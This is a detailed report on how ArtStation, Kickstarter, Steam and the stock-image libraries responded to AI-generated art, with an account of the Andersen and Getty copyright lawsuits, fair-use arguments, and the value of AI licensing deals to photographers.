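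The artists wanted different things from ArtStation. Jon Neimeister, who led 2D art on the game Smite, told 80 Level that AI art didn't belong on the site "without a proper tagging and filtering system". He said that if it flooded the site, art directors would leave and artists would follow them to a replacement. The concept artist Jessie Lam thought tags and filters would not be enough and wanted a ban, because misleading portfolios would waste studios' time and money. Andrew Menjivar, a concept artist at Blizzard Entertainment, also wanted clear rules against AI work, but his main reason was that the technology "works on theft".

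The hiring argument does not depend on copyright. A studio looking for a painter learns little from a picture that nobody painted, even if the developer licensed every image in the training data. A filter would largely address Neimeister's objection if people labelled their work honestly, but it would do nothing about Menjivar's.

Kotaku Australia reported that ArtStation's moderators removed many of the early protest pictures. On 14 December the company said in an FAQ that it had no rule against using AI and did not plan to make one, though it encouraged members to be open about how they worked. It also said it had no deals with AI companies and would not sell members' art. It planned two tags that would let artists allow or refuse the use of their work, one for non-commercial AI research and one for commercial AI. Neither would be on by default.

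The company said it was wary of becoming "a gatekeeper" whose terms would "stifle AI research and commercialization". It limited this concern to AI that respected artists' choices and copyright law, but the qualification did little to calm critics. They objected that ArtStation was giving AI developers' interests the same weight as those of its own members, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. Several prominent game and film artists posted screenshots of themselves deleting their accounts. On 15 December Kole released a new version of the protest image with the words "Round two. You're not listening".

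A day later ArtStation replaced the two planned tags with one, NoAI, which added a machine-readable notice to a project's page. DeviantArt had created this kind of notice five weeks earlier and invited other sites to copy it. ArtStation also changed its terms of service to forbid companies to train generators on tagged work (*NoAI Tagging on Projects*, 2022). Artnet News reported in *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* that members had to tag their works one by one, but ArtStation's page describes an account setting that tagged all current and future projects at once. The page includes a screenshot dated 16 December.

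The tag was still off unless a member turned it on. On 17 December the artist Lillen Art asked the site to turn it on by default, in a tweet quoted in PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators*. Nanitchkov wanted the same, according to PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*.

ArtStation then confirmed that it was hiding protest posts that appeared to break its terms. Carter (2022), in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, could not identify which term they broke, except possibly the one against "spam and other bulk messages". Over the holidays Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, defended leaving the tag off by default. He wrote that turning it on for everyone would make Epic a "You can't make AI" gatekeeper and forbid uses that copyright law might allow as fair use. He said that Epic had no financial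 stake in AI developers and no plan for its own generator.

The protesters eventually got a filter. In January 2023 sellers in ArtStation's marketplace could mark products "CreatedWithAI" and buyers could hide them, as ArtStation's *AI Filters* (2023) describes. On 9 February, eight weeks after the protest filled the trending page, ArtStation extended the option to the homepage and search. The filter relied on people to label their own work, as pixiv's did. ArtStation still allowed AI pictures and left the NoAI tag off by default.

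### Who has to object

Reporting on both protests confused opt-out with opt-in. Artnet News wrote that ArtStation had made "opt-in its default position" to describe an opt-out policy, under which members were included unless they chose not to be.

When DeviantArt launched its AI image generator, objecting could take a lot of work. A member with 2,000 pictures who needed 15 seconds for each would have spent more than eight hours on it, and would then have had to start again on the next site. An account-wide setting cuts that to about a minute, so for members who knew about ArtStation's setting, the work involved was no longer much of an argument against an opt-out system.

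That left the work of members who never changed the setting. Portfolio sites hold pictures by people who have stopped logging in, who don't follow news about AI, or who have died. If one member in ten changes the setting, developers may use the work of the other nine under an opt-out system but of one at most under an opt-in system, even if members' opinions are the same in both cases. The default therefore determines what happens to most of the pictures, and both sides treated it as the main question.

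ArtStation tried to take a middle position, writing that training on untagged work was neither allowed nor forbidden and that copyright law alone would settle the matter. In practice this favoured developers, because they already held that the law let them train on public pictures. Sweeney had a reasonable point that nobody yet knew what courts would allow, and that a blanket prohibition might block lawful uses. But an opt-in would still have let willing artists contribute, and would only have kept developers from using the work of people who had said nothing.

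Artists also doubted that the tag did anything. It is a line of web page code reading "noai" or "noimageai", and a program that collects pictures can ignore it. DeviantArt had changed its terms to require developers to leave out flagged pictures, but it could enforce them only by suing. Members quoted in Dazed's *'I feel betrayed'* called the new default "meaningless" because it gave them only proof that they had not consented. Such proof could still help in a lawsuit, which may be why artists kept fighting over a tag they did not expect developers to obey.

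A tag is also lost when a fan reposts the painting on another website. Developers can still use copies they downloaded before the tag existed.

Spawning, a company co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, ran a website called Have I Been Trained? where people could search LAION-5B for their pictures and mark those they wanted developers to leave out. In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to respect these requests when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, and by March 2023 Spawning had counted 80 million requests.

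Spawning's registry obtained a promise from a named developer, which neither DeviantArt nor ArtStation had done. But 80 million is only about 1.4 percent of the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B, as one would expect when artists have to do the work of objecting. The promise also covered only a future model, so anyone who had downloaded an earlier version of Stable Diffusion could keep using it.

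### Kickstarter and Steam

The crowdfunding site Kickstarter had to decide whether to help fund a new generator from a group called Unstable Diffusion, which wanted to train a model that would be better at human anatomy. Game World Observer reported that the concept artist Karla Ortiz complained on 10 December 2022. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen complained the next day, objecting to the "blatant theft" of artists' work and warning that people could use the tool to make pornography of others without their consent. Both women later sued Stability AI.

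The campaign had raised $56,177 from 867 backers, according to CBR's *Kickstarter bans project involving AI-generated art*. On 21 December, 11 days after Ortiz's complaint, Kickstarter suspended it and the backers got their money back. Chief executive Everette Taylor wrote in Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software* that the company "must, and will always be, on the side of creative work". He listed questions staff would consider, including whether a generator's training data contained work that artists had not agreed to share. He announced no general rule and warned that later decisions might differ.

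The rule, which came into force on 29 August 2023, required disclosure but did not ban AI. Under Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023), people raising money had to say which parts of a project they would make with AI, and their answers appeared on the project page. Anyone developing an AI tool had to explain how the sources of its data handled consent and credit. Kickstarter was unlikely to accept a project whose sources had no system for this, but it named both opt-out and opt-in as examples of one. A developer could therefore satisfy Kickstarter with an opt-out system, which ArtStation's members had protested against in December 2022.

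Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, went from refusing games with AI-generated content to requiring disclosure of it in about half a year. In June 2023 an anonymous developer described on Reddit how Valve had turned down a game containing a few obviously AI-made pictures. Kerr (2023) reported the case on 29 June in *Valve won't publish Steam titles that feature AI-generated content*. Valve had asked the developer to confirm that they owned the rights to everything in the generator's training data, which hardly anyone using a public generator could have done. The developer reworked the pictures by hand and resubmitted the game, but Valve refused it again and returned the fee.

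Valve told PC Gamer (*Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam*) that it did not want to discourage AI, and that its reviews reflected copyright law and "not an added layer of our opinion". Valve did not confirm that the emails posted on Reddit were real, but its statement matched them. The developer had also seen games on Steam that openly used AI, so Valve probably wasn't applying the rule consistently.

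On 10 January 2024 Valve announced changes that would let it release "the vast majority" of games made with AI, according to Game Developer. Developers would describe their use of AI in a questionnaire, and Valve would show customers much of what they wrote. Valve's *Content Survey* separates material that developers make in advance from material that a game generates during play. For the latter, developers must also explain how they will prevent illegal content. Valve still refused games that generate sexual content for adults while being played.

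The law on training was as unsettled in January as in June. Valve had stopped asking where a generator's training data came from. It now checked the finished pictures as it would any others and relied on the developer's promise that they infringed nothing. This removed a small obstacle to selling pictures from generators trained on artists' work, though customers could now see that a game used AI. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the disclosure requirement to marketing and material that players see or hear, which exempted tools such as coding assistants, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Sweeney, whose company runs a rival shop, had recently argued that shops should drop such labels.

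### Protest or business?

If protest drove these changes, policies should have moved towards the protesters' demands soon after they made them. Companies driven by commercial interest should instead have moved towards whatever they could sell, with or without a protest.

| Platform | First position | Later position | Time between | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | removed AI pictures, from 19 September 2022 | sells DALL-E pictures, refuses others (25 October) | 36 days | partnership with OpenAI |
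| DeviantArt | launched DreamUp with works open to outside training unless members objected (11 November) | all works marked "no AI training"; DreamUp stays | under 12 hours | members' protest |
| Clip Studio Paint | announced an image generator (29 November) | cancelled it (2 December) | 3 days | customers' protest |
| Adobe Stock | sold some AI pictures without a public policy | accepts labelled AI pictures (5 December) | not clear | sales in a quiet trial |
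| ArtStation | allowed AI pictures, with no training rule | optional NoAI tag (16 December), filter (9 February 2023) | 3 days and 58 days from the mass protest | members' protest |
| Kickstarter | hosted Unstable Diffusion's campaign | suspended it (21 December); disclosure rule (29 August 2023) | 11 days; about 8 months | artists' complaints, then consultation |
| Steam | refused some games with AI pictures (June 2023) | allows most, with disclosure (10 January 2024) | about 6 months | legal risk, then developers' demand |

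The commercial explanation fits Shutterstock and Adobe. Shutterstock moved towards AI pictures after a training deal and Adobe after a successful trial, and neither was responding to a protest. The commercial explanation also fits Valve's change, because Valve takes a share of each sale and the new rules let it sell more games. However, fear of lawsuits explains Valve's earlier refusals better than either theory.

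DeviantArt, Celsys and Kickstarter reversed quickly after protests, but they gave up little. Celsys dropped an experiment that it had planned to end anyway, and the complaints came from its own customers. Kickstarter usually takes 5 percent of what a project raises, which would have been about $2,800 of Unstable Diffusion's total. DeviantArt changed a default that restricted only outsiders and kept the generator that brought in subscriptions. Protest seems to explain why the companies acted so quickly, and their business interests why they conceded no more.

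ArtStation had the largest protest and made only modest concessions. One likely reason is that Epic earned most of its money from games and its game engine, so cancelled memberships did it little harm. Events after Epic sold the site give this some support. KitBash, which sells 3D models to artists and studios, took over in August 2026 (announced on 10 August; Epic Games, *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, 2026). By early September it had turned the NoAI tag on for every project, old and new, and was working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers. ArtStation wrote that artists "should not have to opt in" to have their work protected (quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*). The protesters had asked for this default in December 2022.

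There are other possible causes besides the change of owner. Blocking tools had improved since 2022, and other platforms were moving in the same direction. 404 Media reported in 2026 that Patreon, where fans pay artists a monthly sum, would block AI training crawlers for all its creators. KitBash still allowed AI pictures on ArtStation, which was the other half of the dispute. When an artist asked why on X, the company agreed that its tools weren't good enough but did not answer the question, according to Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art*.

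## The lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

Developers can ignore an opt-out tag, but a judge can order them to pay. In January 2023, a few weeks after the ArtStation protest, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco, suing on behalf of a large group of people with the same complaint. Getty sued Stability AI in London the same month.

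### The artists' first complaint

The artists argued that the companies had infringed copyright in three ways. First, Stability AI had copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Second, the model contained "compressed copies" of those pictures, so a company that distributed the model was also distributing the pictures. Third, every picture the model generated was an adaptation of the training pictures, and only the copyright owners could authorise adaptations. The artists also sued over the use of their names, the removal of signatures and credits, and DeviantArt's contract with its members.

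The companies asked Judge William Orrick to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. On 30 October 2023, in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), Orrick dismissed nearly all the claims and called the complaint "defective in numerous respects". He let the artists amend most of the dismissed claims. Only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her pictures for training survived. Stability AI disputed the facts but accepted that Orrick could not settle them yet.

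McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the U.S. Copyright Office. American artists own the copyright in a picture as soon as they make it, but generally have to register it before suing. Orrick limited Andersen to the 16 collections she had registered. An illustrator who posts several sketches a week is unlikely to register them all, so the rule probably keeps many of the artists whose work is in LAION-5B out of court.

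The companies also wanted Andersen to list which registered pictures they had used. She had searched for her name on Have I Been Trained?, the site where artists could opt out, and Orrick accepted the results as enough, given that LAION had scraped five billion pictures. Stability AI was easier to sue partly because it had been more open about its training data, while an artist who suspected OpenAI of training DALL-E 2 on her work had no such search results to offer.

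The claim about compressed copies failed because it was unclear. The companies argued that five billion pictures could not be compressed into a working program, and that the artists had themselves described the model as learning concepts mathematically. The artists had also admitted that an output was unlikely to be "a close match" for any training picture. Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" and explain how the model could rebuild a picture.

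He was more sceptical about outputs. He wrote that the artists could not call every output an infringing adaptation, because it was not plausible that every training picture was under copyright. He also doubted that any claim about outputs could succeed unless the artists showed that some output resembled a protected picture.

### What Orrick let through in 2024

The artists filed a longer complaint, joined by seven more artists, including Greg Rutkowski. They added a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion and had released version 1.5. On 12 August 2024, Orrick allowed copyright claims against all four companies to go ahead in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

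This time the artists had better evidence that training pictures remain in the model. They quoted Emad Mostaque, who as Stability AI's chief executive had said in 2022 that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those". They attached pictures that the generators had made from prompts containing the artists' names. They also cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who had got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of some training pictures.

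DeviantArt replied that Carlini's team had tested the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in the data and found only 109 near-copies. That is about one in 3,200, and the rate should be lower for a picture that occurs only once. The artists disputed what the sample implied. Orrick declined to weigh the study before both sides had gathered evidence.

He wrote that the model might store the pictures as mathematical representations, and that this did not block the claim at such an early stage. He cited a copyright treatise that says a film remains the same work whether it is on videotape or disc.

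If Stable Diffusion's weights count as a copy of Andersen's comics, so does every downloaded copy of the weights. DeviantArt had not trained the model, only built DreamUp on top of it. The company warned that the artists' theory would make infringers of the millions of people who had installed such software, but Orrick kept it in the case.

Orrick also let the artists argue that Stability AI had encouraged other people to infringe by giving the model away. Stability AI relied on a line of cases that began with a US Supreme Court ruling on video recorders, which held that a manufacturer isn't liable merely because some buyers use its machine unlawfully. Orrick thought this case was different because the artists alleged that Stability AI had built the product largely from copyrighted pictures and that running it necessarily drew on them.

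Orrick permanently dismissed the claim about missing signatures and credits because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their pictures. He also permanently dismissed the contract claim over DreamUp, which some DeviantArt members saw as a betrayal, because the site's terms of service did not stop it from using a model that others had trained on its members' work, even if it knew about the training.

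### The list of 4,700 names

Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord to show which styles the generator could produce. Five of the artists in the lawsuit were on the list, and they also claimed that it falsely suggested they had endorsed Midjourney. They said the company profited from copies of their "trade dress", the distinctive look by which buyers recognise whose product something is. Rutkowski's, for example, was "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style".

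Copyright doesn't protect style, so the artists tried to challenge imitation through trademark law. Midjourney objected that they wanted a monopoly on entire drawing styles. Orrick agreed that nobody could own "gritty fantasy paintings", and he acknowledged a treatise's statement that courts have almost uniformly refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. But he thought the list and the generator's response to names made the case unusual enough to proceed to the evidence stage.

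In that complaint, Rutkowski, whose name appeared in 93,000 prompts, was not one of the artists suing over registered pictures, so he was relying mainly on the trademark claims. Those claims come closest to what he objected to in 2022, but they are among the least likely to succeed.

### A hearing in September 2027

The next big decision is on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. Orrick will also decide whether the artists may represent everyone in the class. In February 2026 he moved the hearing on both questions from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 at the artists' request, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), which follows AI copyright cases and describes this one as relatively slow.

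On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick gave the artists another extension over Stability AI's opposition and moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027. He wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 8 December 2026 for the first expert reports and 17 June 2027 for the motions. The case has no trial date.

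### Getty in the High Court

Getty lost most of its case against Stability AI, some of it before the judge had to rule, even though it looked better placed than the artists. It had money, lawyers and a catalogue with clear ownership. According to the law firm Clayton Utz's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability AI conceded that some Getty material was in the training data, and some Stable Diffusion pictures carried Getty's watermark.

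Its main claim was that Stability AI had copied Getty's pictures to train the model. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and Stability AI said it had trained the model elsewhere. Getty withdrew the claim during the trial, admitting it had no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). It also dropped its copyright claim about certain outputs, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary. The court therefore never considered whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain.

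That left secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made. Getty argued that the model itself was the infringing copy. British law counts an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have involved unlawfully copying Getty's photographs there, so on Getty's reading the downloaded model was an infringing copy, whether or not it still contained any photographs.

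Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The weights were numbers that training had adjusted, and the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (quoted by the law firm Sidley, 2025). Using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy. If a publisher abroad illegally photocopies a thousand textbooks and uses them to write an exam guide, the photocopies infringe, but the guide does not unless it reproduces the textbooks.

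Lawyers who side with picture owners reply that the model depends on the pictures. *Getty v Stability AI*, an article by another law firm, Carpmaels, argues that Stable Diffusion could not work as it does if Stability AI had not used Getty's pictures, among many others, to set the weights. That is true, but it would be equally true of the exam guide. Getty's better argument is about the wording of the statute and the consequences of the ruling. If the judge is right, a developer could train on anything in a country with loose rules and sell the result in Britain.

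Getty did win narrowly on trade marks. The judge found infringement in certain pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks that early versions of the model had generated. According to another article on Mondaq, brand owners may now have grounds to object when their marks appear in AI pictures. But a developer can deal with that problem by filtering watermarked pictures out of its training data, and LAION had scored its pairs for watermarks from the start.

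Stability AI's general counsel said that the ruling resolved the core copyright concerns. The law firm DWF (2025) quotes a lawyer who thought Stability AI had escaped "on a technicality". Getty said that it had spent "millions of pounds" pursuing a single developer, and asked governments for transparency rules that would spare others the expense, according to *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*. Getty's request makes sense given how it lost, because an outsider can't easily find out where a company trained a model.

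The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to the legal directory Chambers. Her reason, as quoted by Tobitt, was that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none of Getty's pictures.

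A Munich court ruled in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI infringed copyright when it trained its models. The court treated lyrics that a model had memorised as copies held in the model. British judges don't have to follow that ruling. The German and British rulings are compatible, since a model can memorise a famous song and still contain nothing recognisable from most of the photographs it was trained on.

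The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Even if Getty won completely, the ruling would not settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty is no longer arguing that point. Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Getty in California and the film studios

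Getty can still pursue the training claim in the United States. It first sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023 and refiled in California in August 2025. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of the suit, in which Getty accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The trademark claims also survived. Like Orrick in 2024, Thompson decided only whether the claims were plausible.

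Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros followed in September. They have an advantage over Andersen because copyright covers characters. If a user asks for Darth Vader or Bart Simpson and gets a good likeness, a jury can compare it with the original, so the studios don't need to prove that the weights contain copies of their work.

Midjourney's main defence is fair use, and it wants to use the studios' own conduct as evidence. In a filing of 29 June 2026, it argued that if the studios train models on other people's work or invest in tools that do, that is "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use". It also accuses them of "unclean hands". Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reports that the studios' lead lawyer has called this a "fishing expedition". According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios'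 AI Use*, a magistrate judge had already ordered the studios to hand over some data on their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests.

Many companies may be on both sides of this question, as Shutterstock was when it sold training data and ran a generator. But Midjourney's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a studio that trains on its own film archive, or pays for what it uses, has not conceded anything about scraping.

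### Is training fair use?

None of these judges has yet ruled on whether training an image generator is fair use. Orrick left the question for summary judgment because it depends on evidence about how the model works and what it can reproduce.

The developers' best argument is that training uses pictures for a different purpose. People use an illustration for enjoyment or to sell a book, while a training program uses it to adjust weights that also reflect billions of other pictures. The developers' favourite precedent is Google's book search, for which Google scanned whole books without permission. A US appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use because readers could search the books but could not see any substantial part of the text. DeviantArt argued similarly before Orrick, citing the size of the dataset and the artists' apparent inability to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce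 their work.

The comparison fails on competition for customers, because an art director may well use a generated dragon instead of commissioning one, while nobody bought a line of search results instead of a novel. This is the artists' best argument. The developers copied entire pictures, for profit, to build products that sell to the same buyers, and Midjourney advertised its product with the artists' names. Stock libraries licensed pictures for training while the suits were running, so developers can't easily argue that there was nobody to pay.

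Andersen and the other artists still have to show that Stable Diffusion took work from illustrators, and to separate that loss from the decline that had already begun in some of their markets. James Lorin Silverberg, an intellectual property lawyer whom Grant interviewed, says that developers have won some fair use rulings partly because the copyright owners failed to show damage to their market. Meta won such a ruling against a group of authors in 2025. The artists' evidence of harm will probably appear in the expert reports due from December 2026.

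Rulings on text don't decide the cases about pictures. The appeals court that ruled against the developer of a legal search tool in September 2026 covers a different part of the country, so California judges may follow its reasoning but don't have to. In the music publishers' suit over song lyrics, a California judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

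In October 2026 Stability AI asked another court to declare training a general-purpose image model fair use without waiting for evidence. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, had sued over about 104,000 pictures. Stability AI says its outputs share only a "look" with them, such as white backgrounds and camera height, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Car photographs for dealers' websites are meant to look alike, so EVOX has a harder case than a painter or cartoonist would.

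### Who owns an AI picture

US authorities have moved faster on whether anyone can register the copyright in an AI picture. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register one, listing his AI system as the only author. The Copyright Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal in August 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Purely AI-generated work therefore gets no copyright in the United States.

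Thaler made the question easy by claiming that no human had been the author. Most people who use generators claim that they are the authors. In February 2023 the Copyright Office registered the text and page arrangement of a comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the pictures, which its author had made with Midjourney.

Jason Allen, who won the prize in Colorado, told the Office that he had written at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Office asked him to leave the parts made by Midjourney out of his claim. He declined, and the Office refused registration in September 2023. He sued the following year. In January 2025 the Office explained its general view that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result to be its author.

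This partly confirms Getty's worry in 2022 about what it would be licensing. Someone who sells a raw Midjourney picture in the United States can't stop a competitor from copying it. That matters little for a blog illustration but a lot for a game character or mascot that a company wants exclusive use of, so human illustrators have kept an advantage with those clients. That advantage may be small, because a person who redraws part of a generated picture can claim copyright in the part they drew.

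### How long the cases take

A first ruling on the merits means the first decision about which side is right, based on evidence or settled facts. Rulings on whether a complaint is plausible don't count.

| Case | Filed | First ruling on the merits | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler v. Perlmutter (registration) | June 2022 | August 2023 | 1 year 2 months |
| Andersen v. Stability AI | January 2023 | none before the hearing on 29 September 2027 | at least 4 years 8 months |
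| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | 4 November 2025 | about 2 years 10 months |
| Getty v. Stability AI (US) | February 2023, refiled August 2025 | none by December 2026 | 3 years 10 months so far |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | June 2025 | none by December 2026 | about 1 year 6 months so far |
| EVOX v. Stability AI | July 2026 | none by December 2026 | about 5 months so far |

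Copyright suits over AI can move faster than Andersen's. Three authors sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 and got a first substantial ruling ten months later, on 23 June 2025, according to the dates in drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). Andersen's case took 19 months just to establish which claims were plausible, partly because the first complaint was poor. The artists also asked for both extensions in 2026.

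The companies have kept selling their image generators during those years. The artists' 2024 complaint covers Stable Diffusion versions from 1.4 to XL 1.0 and Midjourney versions up to 5.2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 will be five years old by the hearing in September 2027. If Orrick finds that training it was unlawful, he can award damages and order Stability AI to stop distributing it, but he can't retrieve the copies on people's computers. The artists would also have to show that the ruling applies to whatever the companies are selling by then.

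Steam, Kickstarter, Adobe Stock and ArtStation had all adopted AI policies more than a year before any court ruled on an image generator's training or weights.

Delay can also change the legal arguments. Midjourney's claim that its conduct is industry custom grows stronger each year that other companies do the same. Copyright owners gain more evidence of lost work and more paid licences to cite. When judges granted a run of extensions in the book and music cases in 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) described it as unclear which side would benefit, and the same seems true here.

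The clearest losers may be picture owners who waited for the outcome of Andersen. US law gives a copyright owner three years to sue. Stability AI argues that EVOX sued too late, in July 2026, because Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. American courts generally pause the deadline for members of a proposed class while a class action is pending, which may protect many illustrators. Owners outside the class don't get this extension. If the court accepts Stability AI's argument, they could lose their claims over the 2022 models before any judge has decided whether training those models was lawful. The hearing on Stability AI's motion is set for 11 January 2027.

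## Licensing deals and the stock-image business

Owners of large picture collections could earn money from AI without waiting for a court ruling. While Getty was suing Stability AI, Getty and Shutterstock were both selling AI companies access to their libraries.

### From refusing AI to selling to it

Shutterstock started first, with its sales of training data to OpenAI. It has since found partners in Nvidia, Meta and Amazon too, according to Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*

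Developers were paying partly for metadata, meaning the titles, descriptions and keywords that go with each picture. Captions scraped from the web are often poor, but Shutterstock's contributors describe their pictures carefully because customers have to find a picture before they can buy it. In its annual report, Shutterstock lists access to its metadata for AI training among its products.

Shutterstock pays contributors through its Contributor Fund, according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. A photographer whose pictures sell every week therefore gets about the same from the fund as one with an equal number of pictures that never sell. Shutterstock later let contributors opt out of future datasets, but it includes the work of anyone who does nothing, the same default that ArtStation's members had protested.

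Getty took longer, launching its own generator in 2023. It used Nvidia's technology and trained the generator only on pictures it had licensed. It promises to cover customers' legal costs if someone sues them over a generated picture. This addressed one of the two legal concerns that its chief executive, Craig Peters, had given for the 2022 ban, but it didn't settle who owns the copyright in an AI picture. Getty kept refusing AI pictures from contributors, so its policy ended up much the same as Shutterstock's, with each company selling AI pictures only from its own generator.

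Its deals with outside AI companies came later still:

| Library | Partner | Date | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | OpenAI | from 2021 | pictures and descriptions for training |
| Getty | Nvidia | 2023 | joint work on Getty's own generator |
| Getty | Perplexity, an AI search company | 31 October 2025 | display |
| Getty | an unnamed social platform | late 2025 | display |
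| Getty | an unnamed "large AI company" | late 2025 | use of data and creative pictures |
| Getty | OpenAI | 21 June 2026 | display in ChatGPT |

### Display and training

A display licence allows an AI company to show a library's pictures in its product but not to train on them. If someone asks ChatGPT about last night's cup final, it can fetch a Getty photograph and show it beside the answer, much as a search engine would. PPC Land's *Getty Images signs display deal with OpenAI* (2026) explains that this has no effect on the model weights. A user who wants to publish the photograph still has to buy a licence from Getty.

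A training licence gives away more than a display licence. If a library lets a developer train a model on 50,000 photographs of office meetings for three years, the developer's customers can then generate as many images of office meetings as they like, and some of them will stop buying the library's. When the contract ends, the developer has no practical way to remove what the model learned from the photographs, and it can keep selling the model unless the contract forbids it. Under a display licence, the developer would have to stop showing the photographs when the contract ended and pay again if it wanted new ones.

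Licensing images for display suits Getty particularly well because it photographs more than 160,000 news, sports and entertainment events a year. A newspaper reporting on a football match needs a real photograph of the player who scored, which an image generator can't provide.

However, someone who only wanted to see the goal can see it in ChatGPT and may not visit the newspaper that pays Getty for its pictures. Whether the display fee makes up for that depends on terms the companies have not published. The Getty Images (2026) announcement mentions only display, and Gould says the deal does not let OpenAI train on the pictures.

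Besides licensing images for display, Getty earns money by giving customers data and content to train AI models, according to its quarterly report from August 2026, as cited in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026). Peters told investors in March that "custom AI training sets" were a growth opportunity, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Getty Images Holdings Inc Earnings Call*.

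Getty allows the unnamed social platform to show both creative pictures (ready-made scenes for advertisers and designers) and editorial ones (news, sport and celebrities). Its contract with the unnamed AI company covers only data and creative pictures. Getty may have held back its editorial photographs because they are the hardest to replace, though many also lack the signed releases that commercial customers want.

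Getty can sell training data without contradicting its lawsuits, because its complaint is that Stability AI took the pictures without asking. Such sales may help its California case, as evidence that developers pay for training data. A deal to display images is weaker evidence, since the buyer is paying to show the pictures rather than to train on them.

### What a deal is worth to a photographer

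Two contracts that Getty signed with unnamed partners in the last quarter of 2025 give some idea of what contributors might receive. Getty recorded about $40 million of revenue from the contracts that quarter, according to MarketBeat. It has over 600,000 contributors and more than 662 million pictures and videos.

1. Spread evenly among contributors, $40 million comes to about $67 each.
2. Spread evenly over the library, it comes to about 6 cents for each picture or video.
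3. That is Getty's revenue, before it pays contributors. If they get 15 to 40 percent, the usual range for stock libraries according to Newton and Dhole, each picture earns its maker between 0.9 and 2.4 cents.

A photographer with 2,000 pictures in the library would get between $18 and $48.

An ordinary licence costs from under a dollar for customers on large subscriptions to hundreds of dollars for a single prominent use. On a modest $10 licence, the photographer would receive $1.50 to $4, as much as these contracts paid for about 165 pictures.

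The even split is a crude estimate. If the contracts cover only a tenth of the library, each of those pictures earns ten times as much, but that is still only 9 to 24 cents. The contracts run for several years, and Getty expects more income from them, although it recorded a large part of the total at the start. One contract is with a social platform, so not all of the $40 million is payment for AI.

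One advantage of the payments is that they can reach contributors whose pictures rarely sell. But Getty's other revenue in 2025 was more than 23 times as large as its revenue from these contracts. A contributor who loses a twentieth of their ordinary sales to image generators would lose more than the contracts brought them.

### What the libraries earned

The contracts mattered much more to Getty than to any one photographer. Getty Images (2026) reported record revenue of $981.3 million for 2025, up 4.5 percent from roughly $939 million the year before. The $40 million from two contracts accounts for nearly all of that growth. Without it, revenue would have been about $941 million.

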